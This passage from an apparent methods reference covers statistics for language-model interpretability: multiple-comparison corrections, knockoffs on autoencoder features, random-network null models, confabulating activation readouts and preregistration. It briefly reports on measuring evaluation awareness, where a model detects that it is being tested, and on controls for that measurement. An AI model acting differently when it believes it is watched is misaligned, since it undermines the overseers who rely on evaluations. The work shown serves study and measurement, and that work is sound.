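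Layers, models and prompt wordings also count as comparisons when the researcher can choose among them. They don't add comparisons if the researcher combines them before testing. For example, averaging a readout over 25 layers gives one test per token rather than 25. Requiring a difference to appear in all three models also adds no extra chances of a false positive, but accepting a difference in any of the three does.

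Analyses that the researcher tried and dropped belong to the family too. Trying every combination of three models, five layers and two ways of counting makes 30 analyses. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 79%. The chance is lower when the analyses overlap, as they do in practice, but a reader who sees only the successful one can't correct for the other 29. The researcher may not be able to either, if nobody kept a record. This is a strong reason to write down the planned analyses before seeing the data.

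Separate questions can have separate families. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial of two treatments for heart attacks that made 40 comparisons, which they divide into four families. One family covers 15 outcomes after the start of treatment, including deaths in hospital, for which the p-value was 0.0095. Three of the 15 outcomes pass Bonferroni, and deaths are added as a fourth under Benjamini–Hochberg. In a single family of all 40 comparisons, the result for deaths would pass Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least eight of the p-values were 0.01 or less (calculated for this reference). The division is reasonable because some of the other comparisons only checked that the two groups of patients were similar at the start. But a researcher who chooses the division after seeing the p-values can get almost any answer.

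Dividing a family of tests affects the family-wise error rate and the FDR differently. Ten independent families, each with a 5% family-wise error rate, have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. By contrast, according to Benjamini and Yekutieli, controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it overall if the families are large and none consists entirely of true null hypotheses. Exploratory work may not meet the last condition, because some models or layers may show no real difference.

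There is no single right choice of family (the set of tests a correction covers), and critics sometimes ask why it should not include every test a researcher has ever run. The practical solution is to report the number of tests and their exact p-values, so that readers who prefer a larger or smaller family can apply their own threshold.

### Words that cannot pass

A researcher can validly shrink the family by using information that does not reveal the difference between A and B, such as the total number of outputs containing a word. In the invented data, a word that appears in 11 of the 40 outputs cannot reach the 0.000125 threshold on Fisher's test, because its p-value is 0.00015 even if all 11 are on A. Most words in a small data set are rarer than that.

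Tarone's correction doesn't count words that could never pass. Suppose only 50 of the 400 words appear in between 10 and 30 outputs. Every other word has a smallest possible p-value above 0.001, so none of them can produce a false positive at that threshold. The researcher can therefore divide 0.05 by 50 instead of 400. A word found in 12 outputs on A and one on B, with a p-value of 0.0004, would fail Bonferroni but pass Tarone's correction, while "risk" would fail both.

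The choice of correction matters most for small samples. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* simulated data with no real effects and samples of 20 to 40. As the number of tests grew, the family-wise error rate under Bonferroni fell to zero, because the threshold dropped below the smallest p-value the test could produce. With a threshold that low, the correction would also miss every real effect. The Westfall–Young permutation procedure kept the error rate within one standard error of the intended 5%.

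### Using the correlation between tests

The Westfall–Young procedure is a version of max-statistic permutation, which builds its threshold from the most extreme result in each shuffle. For the invented data it works like this:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the 400 words with Fisher's test.
2. Shuffle the A and B labels among the 40 outputs, keeping the words of each output together.
3. Recalculate all 400 p-values and record only the smallest.
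4. Repeat 10,000 times. The corrected p-value for "risk" is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.0022 or less.

Recording only the smallest p-value is enough to control the family-wise error rate. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains that at least one test passes a threshold if and only if the test with the smallest p-value does.

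The method gains power because correlated words provide fewer separate chances for a false positive. If "interest" and "rate" always appear in the same outputs, they always have the same p-value, so the pair counts as one test. In *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) work out the extreme case of perfect correlation. If 400 words formed 50 groups and the words in each group were perfectly correlated, the threshold would be about 0.05 / 50, or 0.001. They also prove that no other method that applies one threshold to all tests has noticeably more power when there are very many tests, the correlations are confined to small groups and few effects are real.

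Rare words also add little to the correction, because they almost never have the smallest p-value in a shuffle. The procedure should therefore compare p-values or another standardized measure. If it compared log ratios, the largest in nearly every shuffle would come from a rare word that happened to fall entirely in one group of outputs. Using Fisher's test for each word also keeps the number of shuffles manageable, since 10,000 are plenty to judge whether a corrected p-value is below 0.05.

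The same method can handle a search over analysis choices. The study of evaluation awareness reported the best of 242 combinations of readout and position. To test that result fairly, researchers could shuffle the labels that record whether the model wrote its symbol, recalculate all 242 results and keep the best one from each shuffle. They could then compare the reported result with the best results from the shuffles.

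### Correction in exploratory work

A common objection is that correction hides real effects, and it does in the invented data. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 400 words really differ, the researcher would expect 10 real hits and 19 false ones without correction. With Bonferroni, each real difference has only about a 3% chance of passing, so the researcher would expect 0.6 real hits and 0.05 false ones. Benjamini and Yekutieli report that such losses of power have led many researchers to ignore the problem of multiple comparisons.

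Exploratory work rarely needs to avoid every false positive, because later tests can remove the mistakes. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) when screening, for example when choosing chemicals to develop into drugs, so that false leads don't overwhelm the next stage. Researchers can also choose a more lenient FDR limit, such as 10% or 20%.

Another option is to publish the whole ranked list with an estimate of what share of it is false. Benjamini and Hochberg's estimate is the number of hits expected by chance divided by the number found. For the 29 words below 0.05, that is 400 × 0.05 / 29, or 69%, close to the true 66%. Tightening the threshold to 0.01 would leave about nine words, with an estimate of 44%. Readers can then see that the list is a set of leads that need checking. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid Bonferroni when screening,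 but it does little to justify presenting uncorrected hits as findings.

An FDR guarantee covers the whole list, not any part of it that the researcher selects afterwards. Suppose A is investment and B is cooking. Sixty words, such as "portfolio" and "oven", differ so strongly that their p-values are close to zero, and the other 340 do not differ. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept the 60 and, on average, about three of the others, so about 4% of the accepted list would be false. But a researcher who ignores the topic words as obvious and reports the remaining three as a discovery about the model's style would be wrong about all three. It is safer to exclude the topic words before testing, using a list written without looking at the outputs.

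*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) presents a method that lets the researcher pick any set of hits, for any reason, and gives an upper limit on how many of them are false. The method tests combinations of null hypotheses as well as single ones. A combination counts as rejected only if its own test and the tests of all larger combinations that contain it are significant. The upper limit is the size of the largest combination within the chosen set that is not rejected. All the limits hold together with 95% confidence, so the researcher can look at many sets before choosing one.

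With a standard test for the combinations that is valid under independence, the limit for the five smallest of the ten p-values above is three, so the researcher can be 95% confident that at least two of the five are real. The limit for the third, fourth and fifth alone is also three, so the researcher can't be confident that even one of them is real. Benjamini–Hochberg accepted all five, which shows how different an average rate is from a confidence limit. Later work such as *Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2025) makes such limits quicker to compute, but the researcher still has to list every hypothesis in advance.

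### Two applications to sparse autoencoder features

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) was an early paper to treat interpretability as a multiple testing problem. It tests which parts of an input, such as words or image regions, affected a model's prediction. The method replaces each part with plausible alternatives, tests whether the original output is unusual among the resulting outputs, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg across the parts.

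Two papers from November 2025 apply multiple testing methods to the much larger dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. This selection did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test.

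The method, Model-X knockoffs, gives every feature an artificial twin. The twins have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A regression then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each feature's score, W, is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its twin's. A feature that adds no information about sentiment is equally likely to score above or below its twin. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features score t or more. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

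(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features. At most 11 features had equally large negative scores, since more would have pushed the ratio above 0.1 (a calculation made for this reference). Because of the added 1, the procedure selects either no features or at least ten at this level, so it would find nothing if only a handful were relevant.

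The guarantee requires a correct model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, which fits these features badly. One of the top ten features is zero in 95% of sentences, while its normally distributed twin is almost never exactly zero. The real false discovery rate could therefore differ from 10%. Running the procedure on shuffled labels would be a simple check, but Enkhbayar reports results only for the real labels.

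The paper also overstates some of its conclusions. It describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can fail because the sample was too small or because another feature carries the same information. It also treats features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although the method depends on useless features getting such scores by chance. The best-supported result is the list of 129 candidates.

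*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a framework for studies with many more features than texts. The framework records whether each feature is active anywhere in each text, as a one or a zero. It then tests every feature and limits the probability of k or more false positives, where k = 1 gives the ordinary family-wise error rate. To find the threshold, it multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number, recalculates all the test statistics and records the kth largest, repeating this 10,000 times. Because the same random number multiplies all of a text's deviations, the threshold accounts for correlations between features, as it does in max-statistic permutation.

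Carlson applied this to an experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The experimenters randomly varied whether the person had joined before or after reading an article. With 12,005 features and k = 1, two features differed significantly between the groups, and both concerned articles. With k = 5, eleven features differed significantly, including ones for mentions of a prestigious author or institution and for expressions of uncertainty.

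The nine additional discoveries come from the more lenient guarantee for k = 5, which allows up to four of the 11 to be false. Plain Bonferroni would accept the same two features as k = 1. If none of the 12,005 features differed, about 1.2 would score as high as the weakest of the 11 by chance, so Benjamini and Hochberg's estimate of the false share is about 11% (both calculations were made for this reference). The 11 features are therefore promising leads, but the guarantee is valid only if the researcher chose k = 5 in advance, and Goeman and Solari point out that nobody knows how to make that choice.

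The mathematical guarantee also applies only to very large samples. It assumes independent texts, no extreme values and a number of texts, n, that is much larger than the fifth power of ln(pn), where p is the number of features. In this experiment, that fifth power is about 1,100 times larger than n (calculated for this reference). Such conditions are often stricter than necessary, and the method may work well here, but the theorem does not prove that it does. Simulations with no real differences would be better evidence.

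In a second application, Carlson analysed 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation and reported 818 discoveries among 3,915 features. The null hypothesis was that a feature never occurs in such answers, which a single occurrence disproves. The analysis had already excluded features that never occurred, so the count of 818 means little. The confidence intervals are more useful, showing for example that between 39% and 55% of people mention inflation or rising prices. Carlson also removed the half of the features that are most common in general text, and notes that researchers should ideally preregister such a filter because it changes the family of tests.

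### Why the surviving effects are too large

Correction reduces the number of false findings, but it makes the estimates of real differences more exaggerated, because chance has to inflate an estimate more for it to pass a stricter threshold. The table shows this for one of the 20 words with a real difference. The last column gives the average estimate among studies in which the word passes, where 1 is the true size.

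| Threshold | Chance of passing | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 0.000125 (Bonferroni for 400 words) | 3% | 2.2 |
| 0.000125, with four times as many prompts | 53% | 1.2 |

With the original sample, the words that pass Bonferroni seem to differ more than twice as much as they really do. Procedures that limit the FDR have the same problem, because they also select results for being extreme. In Carlson's experiment, the features' test statistics ranged from 3.89 to 5.02 in absolute value, and several barely passed, so the differences of 7 to 13 percentage points are probably overestimates.

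Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse and write that their testing approach avoids it. It does when deciding whether a feature matters, but any effect size reported for the selected features would still be too high on average.

Wider intervals can account for the selection. Carlson's interval of 39% to 55% is designed to remain valid when a reader picks the most interesting features from the list, allowing at most four of the intervals to miss the true value. An ordinary 95% interval for the same feature would run from about 43% to 52% (calculated for this reference). Widening an interval does not correct the estimate at its center. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher has to measure the selected words again in outputs that were not used to select them.

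## Controls that statistical correction cannot replace

Measuring a word's use again in new outputs shows whether the difference is real, but not what causes it. A difference can pass every statistical correction and reappear in new data, yet have nothing to do with the subject of the prompts.

### Borrowed words and longer prompts

Suppose "risk" appears in 18 of the 20 outputs on A and 2 of the 20 on B. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0000005 (calculated for this reference), which would pass a Bonferroni correction even in a family of 30,000 tests. The researcher then rereads the prompts and finds that many already contain the word, as in "What are the risks of index funds?"

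| | Outputs on A with "risk" | Outputs on B with "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains "risk" | 18 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Prompt does not contain "risk" | 0 of 2 | 0 of 18 |

Neither row shows any difference between the subjects. The model repeats the word when the prompt contains it, and the prompts about A contain it more often. Anyone who reuses these prompts will get the same result. But the table can't rule out an effect of the subject, because two of its cells contain only two prompts each. The researcher needs new prompts about both subjects that avoid the word.

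Prompt length can cause the same problem. Suppose the prompts on A have 60 tokens and those on B have 20, and the researcher takes a readout at every token and flags a prompt if danger comes up in any readout. If each readout independently has a 1% chance of a false reference to danger, the researcher will wrongly flag about 45% of prompts on A and 18% on B. Taking the same number of readouts from every prompt would remove this bias.

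### A dead salmon made of random numbers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the 2009 brain scan. It uses "dead salmon" specifically for a case where a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the mechanism of interest.

The paper's example uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights in place of the trained ones, so the network has learned nothing about language. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the averages were related to the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several of the main directions in which the activations vary correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

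The correlations are deliberately uncorrected, and according to the paper they would probably not survive correction. The success of probes on a random network is harder to dismiss because their accuracy is real. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review containing "wonderful" still produces different activations from one containing "awful", and a probe can learn the difference. Its accuracy reflects the words in the review, not anything the network learned.

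The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or lacks a needed correction | Standard statistics |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | Reporting how much remains unexplained |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Narrower hypotheses or targeted interventions |
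| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Comparison with a suitable null model |

Corrections for multiple comparisons address only estimation error. They do not fix a mismatch between measurement and conclusion, as when a researcher counts how often a model writes "risk" and draws a conclusion about how it treats a subject. Another control is to run the same analysis on a null model, which is a system or data set built to lack the effect.

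### The test against random networks

The paper's Appendix A turns this comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a p-value by repeated random simulation:

1. Analyse the trained network and calculate a score, T, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including the training of a new probe.
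4. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one.

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring T or more) / (B + 1)

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any B, but, as with shuffled labels, strict thresholds require many repetitions. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for 400 words would take at least 7,999 random networks (calculated for this reference), though the max-statistic method would need far fewer.

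The appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word in 500 sentences | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Final layers significantly better |

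On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, so the usual comparison with chance would have produced a finding at every layer. The null result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers. On geography, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Most of the apparent map was already in these embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. About 38% was still recoverable after all the random layers. The final trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight.

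All the networks read the same sentences, so the p-value does not account for variation among prompts.

Random networks also produce convincing sparse autoencoder features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. The researchers had a language model label the features, then scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a fresh random embedding, which removed the information about which token it was.

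Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A label such as "mentions of dogs" can therefore be accurate without showing that the model learned anything about dogs. This matters less when researchers use features only to tag texts, as Jiang and colleagues do, because their claims are about the texts.

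### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different.

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The input and the architecture produce the result without training | Which learned mechanism is responsible |
| Shuffled labels | Chance | Confounds |
| Rotated activations | A fixed tool gives the same result whatever the activation | Anything a newly trained linear probe finds |
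| Matched neutral prompts | The features that the researcher matched, such as length | Features that nobody thought to match |
| Readout from the wrong activation | The tool's own habits | Whether the readout reflects more than the prompt's text |

Shuffling the subject labels cannot expose a confound with prompt wording, because it breaks the link between subject and wording along with the link between subject and output. Almost no shuffle of the 40 outputs would reproduce a split of 18 to 2, so a word borrowed from the prompt still looks highly significant.

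The score on shuffled data also need not be zero. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of words' properties from BERT's embeddings. The correlation was 0.74 for the real ratings, 0.30 for shuffled ones and 0.01 for pure noise. The shuffled data kept enough of the real ratings' structure to be partly predictable. The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, which its own numbers do not support. Even so, a researcher should compare 0.74 with 0.30 rather than with zero.

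A rotation changes every coordinate of an activation but preserves lengths and angles. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating activations cannot affect a linear probe that uses all the coordinates. If the probe multiplies the activation by a set of weights, applying the same rotation to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single neurons or about a fixed tool such as the Jacobian lens. If the lens still ranks "danger" highly after a random rotation, the ranking probably comes from the lens.

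Matched prompts are the most direct way to control for confounds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure of evaluation awareness by having a model rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use while keeping the task the same. Measured awareness was equal or lower with the rewritten prompts on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

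In the wrong-activation control, the researcher gives the tool an activation from a different prompt and scores the readout as if it came from the original. This catches words that the tool produces for almost any input, such as the common tokens that some lenses favour. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a harder version with natural language autoencoders. They swapped in the description of a closely related text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". After a few hundred training steps, the right description made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable as the swapped one did (our conversion from average log ratios), so the descriptions contain information specific to the activation.

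That information may still come straight from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a method can do well on common tests of such tools without any access to the model's internals. A useful comparison is therefore a language model that reads only the prompt and guesses what the readout would contain.

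Null models can fail too. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared directions in activation space with random directions that had the same pattern of variance as the activations. In one Qwen model, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. The 95th percentile of their similarity was 0.995 out of a possible 1, so no real result could stand out. Reblitz-Richardson proposes rescaling the dimensions to fix this.

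A positive control, a case where the effect should be present, can reveal that a test fails to detect the effect. At one position in one model, directions known to be related scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null distribution's 95th percentile of 0.557, so a low score at that position could not show that a relationship was absent.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

Tests of feature labels can have confounds too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied a test called fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public database of model features. A language model receives a feature's label and several short texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some texts the marks show where the feature was active, while in the others the feature was inactive and a program placed the marks at random.

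The program put more marks on the inactive texts, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, without using the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive texts) of 0.969 on 500 features of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The language models that had done the original scoring reached 0.838. The rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive texts have, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 against 0.844 on 500 new features. The second rule's advantage was unclear on a small sample from another model, Gemma.

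This shows that a high score is possible without using the label, but not that the language models exploited the shortcut. When Chen redistributed the marks so that their number was uninformative, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of the one original scorer tested barely changed. Another scoring model was clearly using the labels. On newly built texts, its predictions of a feature's activation had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activation when it received the right label, and 0.013 when it received a shuffled one.

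The same model had scored higher, 0.478, on Neuronpedia's stored texts. These texts are centred on the token where the feature is most active, and they are shorter, at 17 tokens instead of 64. Either difference could have explained the higher score. Chen varied the two separately and found that the shorter length raised the score by 0.084, while centring changed it by −0.006.

None of this shows that published rankings of features are wrong. A preregistered test found no evidence that the shortcut had changed the order, but in all 200 trials it also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the explanation.

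### Invented details in readouts

Natural language autoencoders produce many false statements that look like findings. Lek and colleagues split the descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims, and these claims took up more than half of each autoencoder's output. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

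The descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. The percentages of unsupported claims could also include accurate statements about the model's own reasoning that the text doesn't mention.

More training does not solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

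Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular claim is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives, and reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which an autoencoder that began its training with implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

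Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since such claims were more often true in their data. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained for accuracy directly by adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

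They also found that their standard autoencoder repeated an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the source text, while a version that reads activations from 12 positions repeated 11.2. Word counts from such readouts therefore partly reflect the words in the prompts, which is how "risk" misled the researcher earlier.

### An error rate for the tool

A researcher might count the readouts that mention danger to support a claim that a model represents danger more often on A. The count is meaningful only if the researcher knows how often the tool mentions danger when the activation does not represent it. This rate will often differ between subjects, because invented details tend to fit the theme of the text. For example, an autoencoder may invent an overdose when the text is about medicine and a recipe when it is about cooking.

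Suppose the tool falsely reports danger in 30% of readouts on medicine and 5% of readouts on cooking, when the model represents no danger in either subject. With 200 prompts per subject and one readout each, the expected counts are 60 and 10, which give a p-value below one in a billion. This is the earlier problem of unequal coding errors, and the same formula applies if the tool and the coder are treated as one instrument.

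Estimating those rates requires cases where the answer is known. Such cases are feasible to get for claims about the text but much harder to get for claims about what a model is thinking. Bazzani and Mossing looked for descriptions suggesting that a model knew it had made something up. They flagged about 1% of descriptions on transcripts where it had made nothing up. That figure applies to one tool, one judge and one question, so a study of danger would need its own estimate.

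A small control sample also leaves the error rate uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 control transcripts, treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor, and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 50 is about 0.5% to 14% (calculated for this reference), so an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% might not differ from the controls. The rewritten prompts provide better evidence because they allow a comparison between two versions of the same task.

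### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of dead salmon artifacts "a low bar". A random network cannot write a sentence, so it is a poor baseline for word counts in ordinary outputs, and a second trained model makes a better comparison. Even for activations, finding a stronger effect than in a random network shows only that training made a difference. If a model writes more warnings on subject A, it may have learned to judge the subject as dangerous, or it may have learned that texts on the subject usually contain warnings. Comparison with a random network cannot distinguish these explanations, because either would produce a stronger effect in the trained model.

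The paper's Appendix B gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal nodes, left and right. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals the input. If a researcher switches off the right node by setting it to 0, the output is still correct, which suggests that the left node produces it. Switching off the left node instead suggests that the right node does. Three explanations (left alone, right alone, or both) fit the network's ordinary behaviour, and testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

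A different intervention shows that both nodes belong in the explanation. If the researcher sets the left node to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the right-alone explanation. Doing the same to the right node rules out the left-alone explanation. This works because the researcher already knows where the two pathways are. In a large model, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would separate them is an open problem.

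## Preregistration and confirmation on new data

Many checks on an exploratory claim work only if the researcher decides some things before seeing the results, such as which words count as danger words or how many tests belong to the family. Preregistration lets other people verify that these decisions came first. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, then files the document with a service that records the date.

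### What a registration fixes

Researchers usually register a study by filling in a short form on a public site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a typical form covers the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the design, the analyses and the rules for excluding outliers, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. The form also fixes the amount of data, which prevents optional stopping, where a researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks right. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p < 0.05 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14% (calculated for this reference).

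In the invented data set, choosing the test after seeing the results can reverse the conclusion. When most uses of "risk" come from one output, G² is significant and Fisher's exact test is not, so a researcher who runs both can report only G². They could also group the leading words under doubt instead of danger, or drop an inconvenient output as an outlier. If a preregistration names the test, the category and the exclusions, readers can spot any of these changes.

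Preregistration does not fix a flaw in the plan, such as prompts on A that already contain "risk" or a judge that wrongly flags more outputs on A. Some plans are also too vague to limit researchers' later choices. For example, "The model is more cautious on A" does not specify the word list, the coder or the test.

Evidence from psychology on the benefits of preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared preregistered studies with others and found benefits for statistical power and research impact. It found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) or the invention of hypotheses after the results are known. One possible reason is that researchers deviate from their plans. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, cite research showing that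 such deviations are frequent and often undisclosed.

### A registration for the invented data set

Suppose the 40 exploratory outputs suggest that the model mentions danger more often on A than on B. A short registration for a new test could look like this.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A larger share of outputs on A than on B contain a danger word. |
| Words | "Risk", "harm", "threat", "warning", "unsafe" and an attached list of their other forms. Nobody may add words later. |
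| Prompts | 100 per subject, drawn at random from a named public collection of user questions, leaving out any that contain a listed word or that appeared in the exploration. |
| Outputs | One output of 100 words per prompt, from a named model version with stated settings. |
| Exclusions | Refusals count as outputs. If a technical error leaves an output empty, rerun it once, then drop the prompt. |
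| Test | Two-sided Fisher's exact test on the number of outputs that contain at least one listed word. |
| Threshold | p ≤ 0.05, with the larger share on A. |
| Stopping rule | Generate all 200 outputs, then test once. |
| Failure | A p-value above 0.05, or a larger share on B. Report either one as a failure to confirm. |
| Limit on the claim | If A no longer has the larger share without "risk" and its other forms, claim a difference only for "risk". |

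The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. The exclusion rule matters because a refusal may itself contain the word "harm", so deciding how to handle refusals after seeing them could change the result. The last row can only narrow the claim, so it cannot confirm a hypothesis that has already failed.

The failure row is easy to leave out. Without it, a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.3 might decide that the word list was too short, add "caution" and "beware", and test again. The longer list may well be better, but using it creates a new hypothesis, which must be tested on new prompts.

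### Outputs that exist before the registration

Anyone can run a released language model in private, look at the outputs and register the study afterwards, whereas a clinical trial has to wait for its patients. Suppose the two subjects do not differ, and a researcher privately tries 14 sets of prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one set gives a significant result is 51% (calculated for this reference). The researcher can then register that set and "confirm" the result, because the same prompts will produce similar outputs again.

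People who test statistical methods on simulated data have the same problem, because they also generate their own data. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends preregistered protocols for such simulation studies, and *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) discusses when registration is worthwhile.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Vaccaro is responding to researchers who see little benefit in registering such experiments. To show how much the choice of version can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined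 nine models with different system prompts, questions and other settings to create 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and some showed more than people usually do. Part of this spread must come from real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could still pick three models that agree and present their agreement as a robust finding.

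Vaccaro's registration template has fields for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the treatment of refusals. If a language model scores the outputs, its version and instructions belong there too. Researchers who plan to test several models or wordings must list them all in advance and report every result. They can adapt the design after a pilot if they write down the decision rules first.

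Under the template, researchers address private runs mainly by disclosing how many prompt versions and models they tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

A public random draw requires less trust. The researcher could register a numbered pool of 10,000 questions per subject and a rule that uses next week's lottery numbers to select 100 of them. Searching in private for a lucky set of prompts would be useless. The researcher could still run the whole pool in private, but any difference that holds across it is real for that pool. A random draw does not stop someone from adjusting a judge's instructions until the judge finds more danger on A, because that bias would affect the whole pool.

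### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered test on a model that is not yet public:

1. Develop the prompts and the analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

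Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which a language model labels texts and no real effect exists. In the first, the model classified 100 peer reviews as human-written or AI-written. The reviews were from 2020, before AI-written reviews were likely. In the second, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. In the full set of diaries, the second day had fewer calories about half the time. Thomas and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to find AI-written reviews or a fall in calories. They used 11 configurations that differed in wording, sampling settings and whether the model received ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as the one with fewer calories in at least 53% of pairs.

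The experiment covered 20 models from four companies. Fourteen came out before the registration on 25 March 2026 and six after it. The last column was calculated for this reference from the published results.

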